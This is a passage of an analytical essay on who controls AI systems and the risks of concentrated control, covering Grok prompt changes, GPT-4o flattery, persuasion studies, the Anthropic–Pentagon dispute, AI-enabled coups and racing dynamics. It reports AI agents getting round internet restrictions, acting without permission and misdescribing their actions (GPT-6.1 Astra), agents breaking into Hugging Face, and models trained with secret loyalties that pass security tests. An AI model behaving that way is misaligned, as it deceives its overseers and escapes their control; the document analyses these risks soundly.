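In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, first released in 2024, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures, then had the models rate how favourably each description portrayed its subject. Models from different parts of the world favoured different people and values, and so did models from different American companies.

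The title overstates what this design can show. Each company trained its own model, so the comparison can't separate the controller's influence from other differences between the systems. Buyl and colleagues also found that the same model, with the same creator, gave different assessments in different languages. Differences in the text available in each language probably explain some of that variation, and may explain some of the difference between countries too.

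The chatbot Grok provides better evidence, because its instructions changed while the model apparently stayed the same. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, which answers posts on his social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a question about a baseball player's earnings. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation. If so, whoever had access to the prompt controlled Grok for those hours, regardless of the company's rules. xAI promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's prompts.

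In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to new instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The instructions had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. This is the company's account of its own failure, but outsiders could check part of it because xAI was by then publishing its prompts.

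So a few sentences from a controller can greatly change what a system does. But the July instructions didn't mention Hitler, and xAI deleted the posts. A different model given the same instructions might only have been rude. The result depended on the combination of instructions and model, as in the table of invented harm scores.

GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, changed while remaining under OpenAI's control. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people and endorse their doubtful ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it.

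Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a model that flattered people, and no user had asked for one, but users helped produce it by approving of pleasant answers one at a time. OpenAI's intentions therefore don't explain the flattery. The company did control the model's release and withdrawal, so the case fits the weakest version of the claim that an AI's controllers determine its effects.

All three changes were easy to notice because the replies were so strange, and the companies reversed them within days. If a company deploying a chatbot told it to be slightly kinder about one political party, the change would probably attract much less attention.

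### Steering that people don't notice

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this kind of influence in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had suggestions from an assistant built on the early language model GPT-3. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. People who had the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey straight afterwards, their own opinions had also moved towards that side. Most of them hadn't noticed that the assistant was biased.

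A quick survey can't show lasting changes of opinion, and few people have firm views on whether social media is good for society. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested more contentious subjects, such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, even when people were told about the bias before or after writing.

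Other participants read similar suggestions as ordinary text, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect. People seem easier to influence when suggestions arrive in the middle of their own sentences. If so, close coupling makes an aid both a better candidate for being part of someone's thinking and a more effective way to steer that person.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues came closer to changing only the controller in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden instructions to lean left or right, or with no such instructions. People in both parties moved towards the chatbot's side after an average of about five exchanges. Those who said they knew more about AI moved less. This is consistent with the failure of the warnings, since people who know about AI may differ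 in other ways, and understanding a system takes longer than reading a warning.

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured deliberate persuasion by having nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Further training for persuasion, which the developer controls, made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Changing its instructions, which the deploying firm can do, made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

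Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If a conversation moved someone by 10 points on a 100-point scale, about 4 points would remain, which is a lot for a single conversation.

By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are better evidence of influence than survey answers. But people in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, while someone at home can close the chat. The results show how far a controller could steer willing listeners, but they don't measure how often controllers do this.

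### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The controllers of an AI system can disagree. The US government had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company whose tools were used for classified work. The Defense Department wanted access to Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using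 Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that label is typically reserved for companies from countries that threaten the United States.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts split over them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one law, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about risk, whatever the developer's motives. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

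The majority's reasoning depended partly on who controls a model after delivery. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version of Claude. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Training does give a developer lasting influence, since the tendencies it produces remain in the model, but any company that replaced Anthropic would have the same influence.

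The replacements may not have offered the department fewer restrictions. OpenAI says its own defence contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two companies' terms may still differ in wording, or in who decides whether a particular use breaks them.

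Anthropic had lost the argument about terms and Hegseth had ordered Claude's removal by late August, but people in the department kept using it after that deadline. Several told the BBC that Claude was still supporting intelligence work and military operations against Iran shortly before the department said its use had stopped. Claude was built into Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates.

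Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play". Both may be right, because a replacement can take a long time to install and still work well afterwards. But Palantir has a commercial reason to say the change went smoothly.

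On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support of Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

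The state was the strongest controller in this dispute, but it didn't get Claude without the restrictions, as it had first asked. It could only stop buying. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still completed one of the largest stock-market listings in history on 19 November. A smaller developer might have had to agree to the state's demand.

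### If the assistant is part of the user

The Pentagon lost a supplier. If an AI assistant can be part of a person's thinking, someone who loses one has a more serious complaint than the Pentagon does. A company that retrained the assistant would change how that person thinks, and a company that withdrew it would remove some of her ability to think. AI would then extend human intellect and its controllers would determine its effects, which means that somebody else would decide how part of her mind works.

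Chalmers says that stealing a phone would be "more akin to assault" if the extended mind hypothesis is right (quoted in Stronge 2026, *The ethics of extension*). Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission, or remove part of it because she can no longer afford it. They also think she should own whatever she creates with a tool that extends her mind, whereas she would share ownership with a separate collaborator.

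Stronge thinks Clark and Chalmers neglected the companies behind the devices. He asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's mind, or to have a company fill that part with advertisements. He wants public funding, cooperative ownership and democratic oversight of such technologies, and assistants that run on the user's own device. A public agency that ran everyone's assistant could still retrain it overnight. Running the assistant on the user's own device would take that power away from both companies and governments, though the user might have to accept a less capable model.

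Gutoreva and colleagues want a person and an AI system to regulate each other, but this can't last long if a company can replace the system without asking the person.

Users objected strongly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. Bye and Kuhlmann report an estimate that the retirement affected 800,000 users. Bye and Kuhlmann complain that institutions treated the protests as a symptom of unhealthy dependence and didn't consider what users said they had lost. That complaint is fair, because users know best what they valued in the model.

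Still, the protests aren't good evidence that GPT-4o had become part of anyone's mind. The removal test asks whether users thought less well without it, and nobody seems to have checked. Someone who misses a model as she would miss a friend is also treating it as a separate being. Her loss may be just as painful, but it is different in kind from what Otto would lose if someone took his notebook.

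### Services that people can leave

The opposing view is that an assistant is a service. The user chose it, agreed to its terms and can go elsewhere. A commuter may arrange her life around a bus route, but the bus company doesn't harm her mind by cancelling it. Most chatbot users also wouldn't meet Clark's conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind, especially if they check what the chatbot tells them.

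A strict right against interference would also protect faults. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If users had been entitled to keep that version, those who most enjoyed the flattery would probably have kept it. But the same right would have let users refuse the flattering update, which nobody had agreed to.

The service view's weakness is that it assumes leaving is easy. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) lists several obstacles. Users may find the system addictive or lose the ability to manage without it, and society may come to expect everyone to use one, as it now expects everyone to have a smartphone. Even with the US government's resources and a deadline, the Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using one company's models.

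People can have rights over things they depend on without owning them. In many countries a landlord must give a tenant notice, even though the tenant agreed to the lease and could live somewhere else. Similarly, a law could require a company to announce important changes to an assistant, keep the old version running for a few months unless it was dangerous, and let users take their stored instructions and conversations to a competitor. A court could apply this law without deciding whether the assistant is part of a user's mind. Telakivi and colleagues cite an argument by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink that the main questions about autonomy, privacy and manipulation are the same whether a device is part of the mind or only influences it.

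### Who is responsible when an extended person does harm?

Suppose a doctor relies so closely on a diagnostic system that it counts as part of her thinking, and she misses a tumour because the system did. The mistake then seems to be hers. Hernández-Orallo and Vold pointed out that this could suit companies. Software licences usually place responsibility on the user, and where the law forbids a system to work alone, a company could instead employ a person extended by the system, who would take the blame for decisions she had hardly made. So users can cite the extension claim to demand protection from a company, but the company can also cite it to hold them responsible for what its product does.

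Telakivi and colleagues ask whether using an extender can change a person's moral responsibility. On the account they use, a person is morally responsible only if she can choose freely, can weigh moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on them. Riku, one of their invented characters, can't recognise other people's emotions, so he upsets them without noticing. A helmet that detects emotions lets him notice and respond, so he becomes responsible for how he treats people in situations where he wasn't before. Another character, Reko, becomes less responsible because he lets an app plan his days until he no longer feels that the decisions are his.

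One suggestion is to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent but treat Reko's app as something outside Reko that gets in his way. This matches what most of us would say about blame. But it requires us to decide how responsible a person is before we draw the boundary of that person, so we can't then use the boundary to work out whom to blame.

If someone secretly puts alcohol in a driver's drink and she crashes, we blame the person who did it, even though the alcohol affected her own brain. If she drank knowingly, we blame her. Responsibility depends on who caused the change and who knew about it, and the location of the change hardly matters. Likewise, if a company quietly retrained the doctor's system to flag fewer healthy patients, and this made it miss more tumours, the company would be responsible for the tumours she missed as a result, even if the system was part of her mind.

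Courts can often apply this approach to the layers of control. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and, according to the Canadian tribunal that heard the case, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The airline had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could have corrected it, while the customer had no reason to doubt what it told him.

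Responsibility is harder to assign when each controller knew only part of what was going wrong. A developer may not know that a hospital uses its model for diagnosis, and the hospital may not know that an update has made the model worse at it. The doctor may not know about the update either, but she can still be at fault for accepting an answer she had the time and skill to check. Nobody can reasonably expect her to allow for instructions to the model that she can't see, so a company that keeps them secret should bear more of the blame for their effects.

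## What could a few controllers do with very capable AI?

Andreessen found it reassuring that people control AI. C. S. Lewis and Norbert Wiener, who wrote before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, thought we should worry precisely because people control powerful technology.

### Power over nature and power over people

In *The Abolition of Man*, his 1943 lectures, C. S. Lewis argued that what we call Man's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. A passenger who pays for a flight has no power of his own, he argued, because the owners or the government can refuse to let him fly, and someone else may use an aeroplane to bomb him.

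Lewis didn't think public ownership would solve this, since it would only move the power to a government. He thought the power could also reach people not yet born. If one generation learned to shape its descendants' minds, those descendants would have better machines but less power, because earlier planners would have decided how the machines were used. He expected a few hundred people to end up ruling billions.

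His claim is too general. Someone vaccinated against smallpox keeps her immunity whatever the manufacturer later decides, so some power over nature does pass to the person who receives it. A downloaded language model is more like the vaccine, but a company can cut off access to a model on its servers, much as an airline can refuse someone a flight.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) discussed a machine for governing that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had imagined in *Le Monde*. The machine would collect information about markets and opinion, predict what people would do, and so make the state the best-informed player in every contest. The state could then offer everyone else a choice between ruin and "planned co-operation". Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of anyone by itself, but he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would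 use it to control everyone else. He thought people were safe so far because no machine could account for the wide range of things they might do. AI has since become much better at predicting and persuading people, so this protection is weaker now.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge warned that extending people's minds could be dangerous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected intelligence greater than ours to arrive within thirty years, either as AI or as people whose abilities computers had amplified. He had hoped that amplifying people would be safer than building AI. But an informal reviewer pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that humans had evolved over millions of years to be competitive, and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Andreessen also reasoned that AI is less dangerous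 because it didn't evolve, but the same premise implies that an amplified person is more dangerous than AI. So even if AI does extend human intellect, that could be bad for anyone whose intellect it doesn't extend.

### Why rulers need other people

Vinge also repeated Drexler's remark about advanced manufacturing, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. At present, governments depend on soldiers, officials and workers to guard borders, collect taxes and arrest crowds, and these people can refuse, work slowly or warn the public.

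In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops were slow to carry out their orders, and legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law that night. If AI did this work and always obeyed, leaders could give such orders without the risk that troops would refuse or stall.

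Suppose a president who has lost an election can stay in office only if the people in 50 key posts, such as commanders, police chiefs and election officials, all cooperate. If each is 90 per cent likely to cooperate and they decide independently, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If obedient AI systems take over 47 of the posts, only three people still have to cooperate, and the chance rises to 73 per cent.

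| Posts still held by people | Chance that all cooperate, if each is 90% likely to | If each is 99% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |

The numbers are invented, and assuming independence may overstate the importance of automation. An officer who expects everyone else to obey will probably obey too, which is why coup plotters try to seize television stations. If all 50 did what the others did, the chance before automation would already be 90 per cent. So automation removes a strong check only where people would have decided independently.

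The AI systems could also refuse, but if all 47 are copies of one model, they are likely to obey or refuse together, so they add only one decision-maker. If that model is 90 per cent likely to obey, the president's chance falls only from 73 to 66 per cent. If the plan instead needed three independently built models, each 90 per cent likely to obey, the chance would fall to 53 per cent.

### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

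Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) gave the most detailed account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy.

The most direct way to seize power is for a head of state or a general to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. He might have a respectable reason at first, such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign rival. Leaders of an AI company could instead train a model that is secretly loyal to them. The model would pass its security tests, the army would install it, and it would later turn on the government. If the model helped build its successors, it might pass the same loyalty on to them. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves and use it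 for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, gaining power gradually before any open coup.

This argument assumes that AI will outperform human experts at the relevant work, that it will do what its controllers intend, and that only a few organisations will have it. AI doesn't yet outperform human experts at everything a coup needs. Besides software, replacing soldiers takes drones and robots, which a parliament can see in a budget. Davidson and colleagues answer that a plotter wouldn't have to replace the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

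A coup of this kind also depends on obedient AI. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face might expose the plot by doing something conspicuous that nobody had ordered. Such a coup therefore becomes easier as developers get better at making AI obey. No one has yet carried one out, so any estimate of its probability is a guess, but it is plausible enough to prepare for.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. They think even powerful people should support these measures, since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. That motive will weaken if one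 company or leader pulls ahead.

Some of the safeguards would be hard to write down. After a disputed election, each side may accuse the other of attempting a coup, and a model that refused to help either would hamper the legitimate government too. Having several suppliers stops one company from putting a hidden loyalty into every system, but it also lets a government replace a supplier that objects. When Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, both of which would reduce the need for human cooperation, the Pentagon could look for another company.

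### Who gets the gains

A group could also gain power over everyone else without breaking any law, if AI made workers less necessary. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023) examined a thousand years of technology in *Power and Progress*. They reject the assumption, which they call the productivity bandwagon, that wages rise more or less automatically when technology raises productivity.

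For workers to benefit, in their view, technology has to make additional workers valuable to employers, which it often does by creating new tasks. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a week, and new machines let two people make 150. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 75. But if a third worker would add nothing, the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Workers also need bargaining power, through unions, votes or the threat of leaving, to claim a share of what they produce.

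Mills and ploughs improved in medieval Europe, but lords and monasteries took much of the gain, and some lords and monasteries forced peasants to use their mills. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seeds, made American cotton far more profitable after 1793. It also helped slavery spread, and the enslaved people who grew the cotton got none of the profit. Acemoglu and Johnson find that pay and conditions for most British workers improved little during the first decades of the industrial revolution. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and new industries created jobs, unions grew, more men could vote, and wages rose.

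Robert Allen offers another explanation of the British case in "Engels' Pause" (2009). He estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen attributed the delay mainly to a shortage of capital. Early factories raised the return on investment, so more income went to profits, and wages caught up after owners had invested enough of those profits. The timing partly supports him, because wages began to grow faster in the 1840s, when most working men couldn't vote and few belonged to a union. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that strikes, riots and the fear of revolution gave workers some power before they had the vote. The two causes are hard to separate with one country's history.

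Even if Allen is right about Britain, his explanation offers little reassurance about AI. More investment raised wages because new mills and railways needed people to run them. If AI could run new businesses, owners could keep investing without needing many more workers.

This gives another reason to prefer augmentation to outsourcing. Acemoglu and Johnson favour "machine usefulness", their term for technology that helps people do more, and count Engelbart among its pioneers. When AI assists a worker, her employer still needs her, so she can ask for more money or refuse to falsify a safety report. A worker who has only handed a task over to AI may find that her employer can do the same without her.

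### The case that control will spread

All these warnings depend on control staying with a few people or companies. At present, several companies make leading models, and people can use capable ones cheaply or for free. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, so the developer no longer controls every copy.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were also close to one another, all scoring between 155 and 160.

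Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The figure also depends on the test. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on questions about assembling furniture from photographs. The newsletter Interconnects points out that such indexes test models in simple, standard setups, without the coding software that developers train them to use. But people seem to be getting real work out of open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two recent ones, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

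A four-month lag is short for most purposes. A company that charged excessive prices or made its assistant favour one party would soon lose customers to a rival with a model nearly as good. Existing law also helps. Competition authorities can block mergers, courts can overturn unlawful orders, and attempting a coup is a serious crime.

Four months may still be long enough to seize power, since a coup can succeed or fail in a night. The lag also covers only models that outsiders can test, while people in the position of Lewis's airline owner would be using models they had not yet released. And a copy of the weights is of limited use without computers to run it. A university might run a hundred copies of an open model while a large company runs a million copies of a better one.

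Legal protection also depends partly on people whom AI might replace. A judge can declare an order unlawful, but the judgment has effect only if police, soldiers and officials act on it. If a ruler had replaced them all with AI systems that ignored the judgment, the judge would have little power.

### When more people have it

The strongest reason to limit access is that some people would use very capable AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Suppose five companies have such a system, and the leaders of each have a 1 per cent chance per year of trying to seize power with it. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is about 5 per cent. Suppose instead that a million people have the system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a mass attack. The chance of at least one attempt is about 63 per cent.

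These invented figures don't show that wide access is worse. Many attempts would fail, defenders could use the same AI, and a mass attack might be easier to recover from than a permanent dictatorship. But spreading control reduces the danger of dictatorship while increasing the danger of a mass attack, and nobody can reverse the decision to publish a model.

People who worry most about concentrated power want governments to protect open models, enforce competition law and avoid licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this side, since they prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting who has AI. People who worry more about misuse want governments to keep the most dangerous models inside a few closely supervised organisations. Supporters of each policy tend to play down its drawbacks.

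| What a government could do | Effect on attempts to seize power | Effect on misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Allow developers to publish their best models | Harder, if other groups also have enough computers | Easier, and impossible to reverse |
| Keep the best models in a few supervised organisations | Easier for the people who run or supervise them | Harder |
| Require developers to give many vetted groups monitored access | Harder, unless the developer can suddenly cut them off | Somewhat easier |

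The third policy is close to what Davidson and colleagues propose. It seems the best of the three for models that could help someone kill thousands of people, but the case for publishing is much stronger for less dangerous models. Acemoglu and Johnson would do more about ordinary economic power, for example by breaking up the largest technology companies, taxing digital advertising, and ending tax rules that make it cheaper to buy a machine than to employ someone.

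### What developers must do by law

Governments have so far mostly required developers to assess dangers and report them. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer AI in its member states. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A change to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

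New York's RAISE Act is also binding and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed its own law for developers, SB 315.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

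An outside auditor could look for secret loyalties if the company allowed it. But these measures restrain governments much less than they restrain companies. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which includes many of the systems a coup would need. Trump said he would choose the person to oversee the White House accord, so it offers little protection against a president misusing AI.

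## Would well-meaning controllers be enough?

AI could still do harm even if every controller wanted it to do good, no president tried to use it to stay in office after losing an election, and no company hid a secret loyalty in its models. The controllers may not get what they intend, or competition may lead them into choices they would all rather avoid. Some harm may also come from millions of sensible decisions, without anyone having decided on the result. These harms would go beyond honest mistakes, which should be nearly all people have to fear from well-meaning controllers if controllers decide whether AI's effects are good or harmful.

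### The purpose put into the machine

In 1950 Norbert Wiener worried that some people would use machines to control everyone else. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he explained how a machine could also ruin people who had no wish to control others. For example, a machine that learns military strategy from war games learns to win by the rules of the game. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that when people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

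A health minister could make the same mistake by telling an AI agent to shorten hospital waiting lists. The agent might make the referral forms so long that doctors stop filling them in, which would shorten the lists but leave the patients as ill as before.

Wiener also thought people could lose control by being slow, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, when an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions in September 2026, the company's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. That agent had only reached a public chatbot, but the same delay could matter much more with an agent that was copying itself to other computers.

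One reply to Wiener is that language models understand people much better than his war-game machine would have. If the minister asked a current model whether she would be happy with longer forms, it would almost certainly say no. She could also try the agent in one hospital and correct her instructions before using it everywhere. Both safeguards make the kind of accident Wiener described less likely. But a system can represent what someone wants without pursuing it, just as a salesman can know that a customer wants a cheap, reliable car and still sell her an expensive one.

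### Would it matter who built it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the charity that Karnofsky reviewed in 2012. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody using present methods could give a superintelligence the purpose they wanted. It therefore wouldn't matter who built it. The argument has roughly five premises:

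1. Developers grow AI systems and don't design them in detail, so nobody can tell from the numbers a system learns in training what it will pursue.
2. Training a system to behave in some way may leave it wanting something else. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people now enjoy sweeteners with no calories.
3. Few of the goals a system might acquire in this way would be best served by keeping people alive, and people use land and energy that the system could use for something else.
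4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Developers would have only one try. They can learn from failures while a system is too weak to kill them, but methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first strong one.

If all five premises are true, superintelligence belongs in the row of our earlier table with a harm score of 95 under either controller. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). That is much lower than the book's title implies, but it would still justify drastic precautions.

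The philosopher William MacAskill, in a critical review, objected to the comparison with evolution. Developers can test a system in many situations (including ones meant to tempt it), correct its behaviour in detail, and examine its internal workings. Evolution had no goal of producing people who would care about leaving descendants in a world of supermarkets. He also pointed out that an imperfectly aligned system needn't be catastrophic. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, focused on the premise that there would be only one try. This premise depends on AI suddenly becoming vastly more powerful, an assumption she thought the book did too little to defend. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each generation before building the next.

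Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no safe test can reproduce the situation that matters most, where the system really could overpower people. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't make tests worthless. We can't test how a general would behave with absolute power either, but we still learn something from how he behaves with less.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came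 to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports both sides. The model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. In some tests it also did not accurately describe what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

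OpenAI had made progress on what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its authorised scope. Wiener had expected something like this. He compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters, and concluded that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

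OpenAI wanted an obedient model, got one that was in some ways less obedient than the last, and had to investigate why. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's first two premises. But OpenAI found the problem in testing and gave up its planned October launch, which a less careful developer might not have done. So it mattered who built this model, as Amodei would expect.

We can learn less from this case about superintelligence, because GPT-6.1 Astra could not stop OpenAI from shelving it. A more capable model that misreported its actions more skilfully might pass the tests. Shelving a model also keeps it from customers but doesn't necessarily stop its developer from running it. Internal use can do harm too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside an OpenAI test. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors asked whether AI can be controlled at all. Present models seem to be only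 partly controllable.

### Two developers who would rather slow down

A developer that can hold back a dangerous model may still fear what its competitors will do. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth 100 points. If they work at the same pace, each gets half. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 90 and the other gets 10. A disaster could also leave both with nothing. The chance of that is 5 per cent if both slow down, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race.

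If both slow down, each can expect 0.95 × 50, or 47.5 points. The first column of the table is for a developer that cares only about profit. In the second column, the developer also counts the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which we set at 200 points. In the third, it also believes that its rival would use AI badly, and counts a loss of 1 point for every point of the market the rival gets.

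| What happens | Counts only profit | Also counts harm to others | Also distrusts its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 47.5 | 37.5 | −10 |
| It races and the rival slows down | 72 | 32 | 24 |
| It slows down and the rival races | 8 | −32 | −104 |
| Both race | 30 | −50 | −80 |

The first column shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (72 rather than 47.5) or races (30 rather than 8). Both therefore race and get 30 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 47.5 each.

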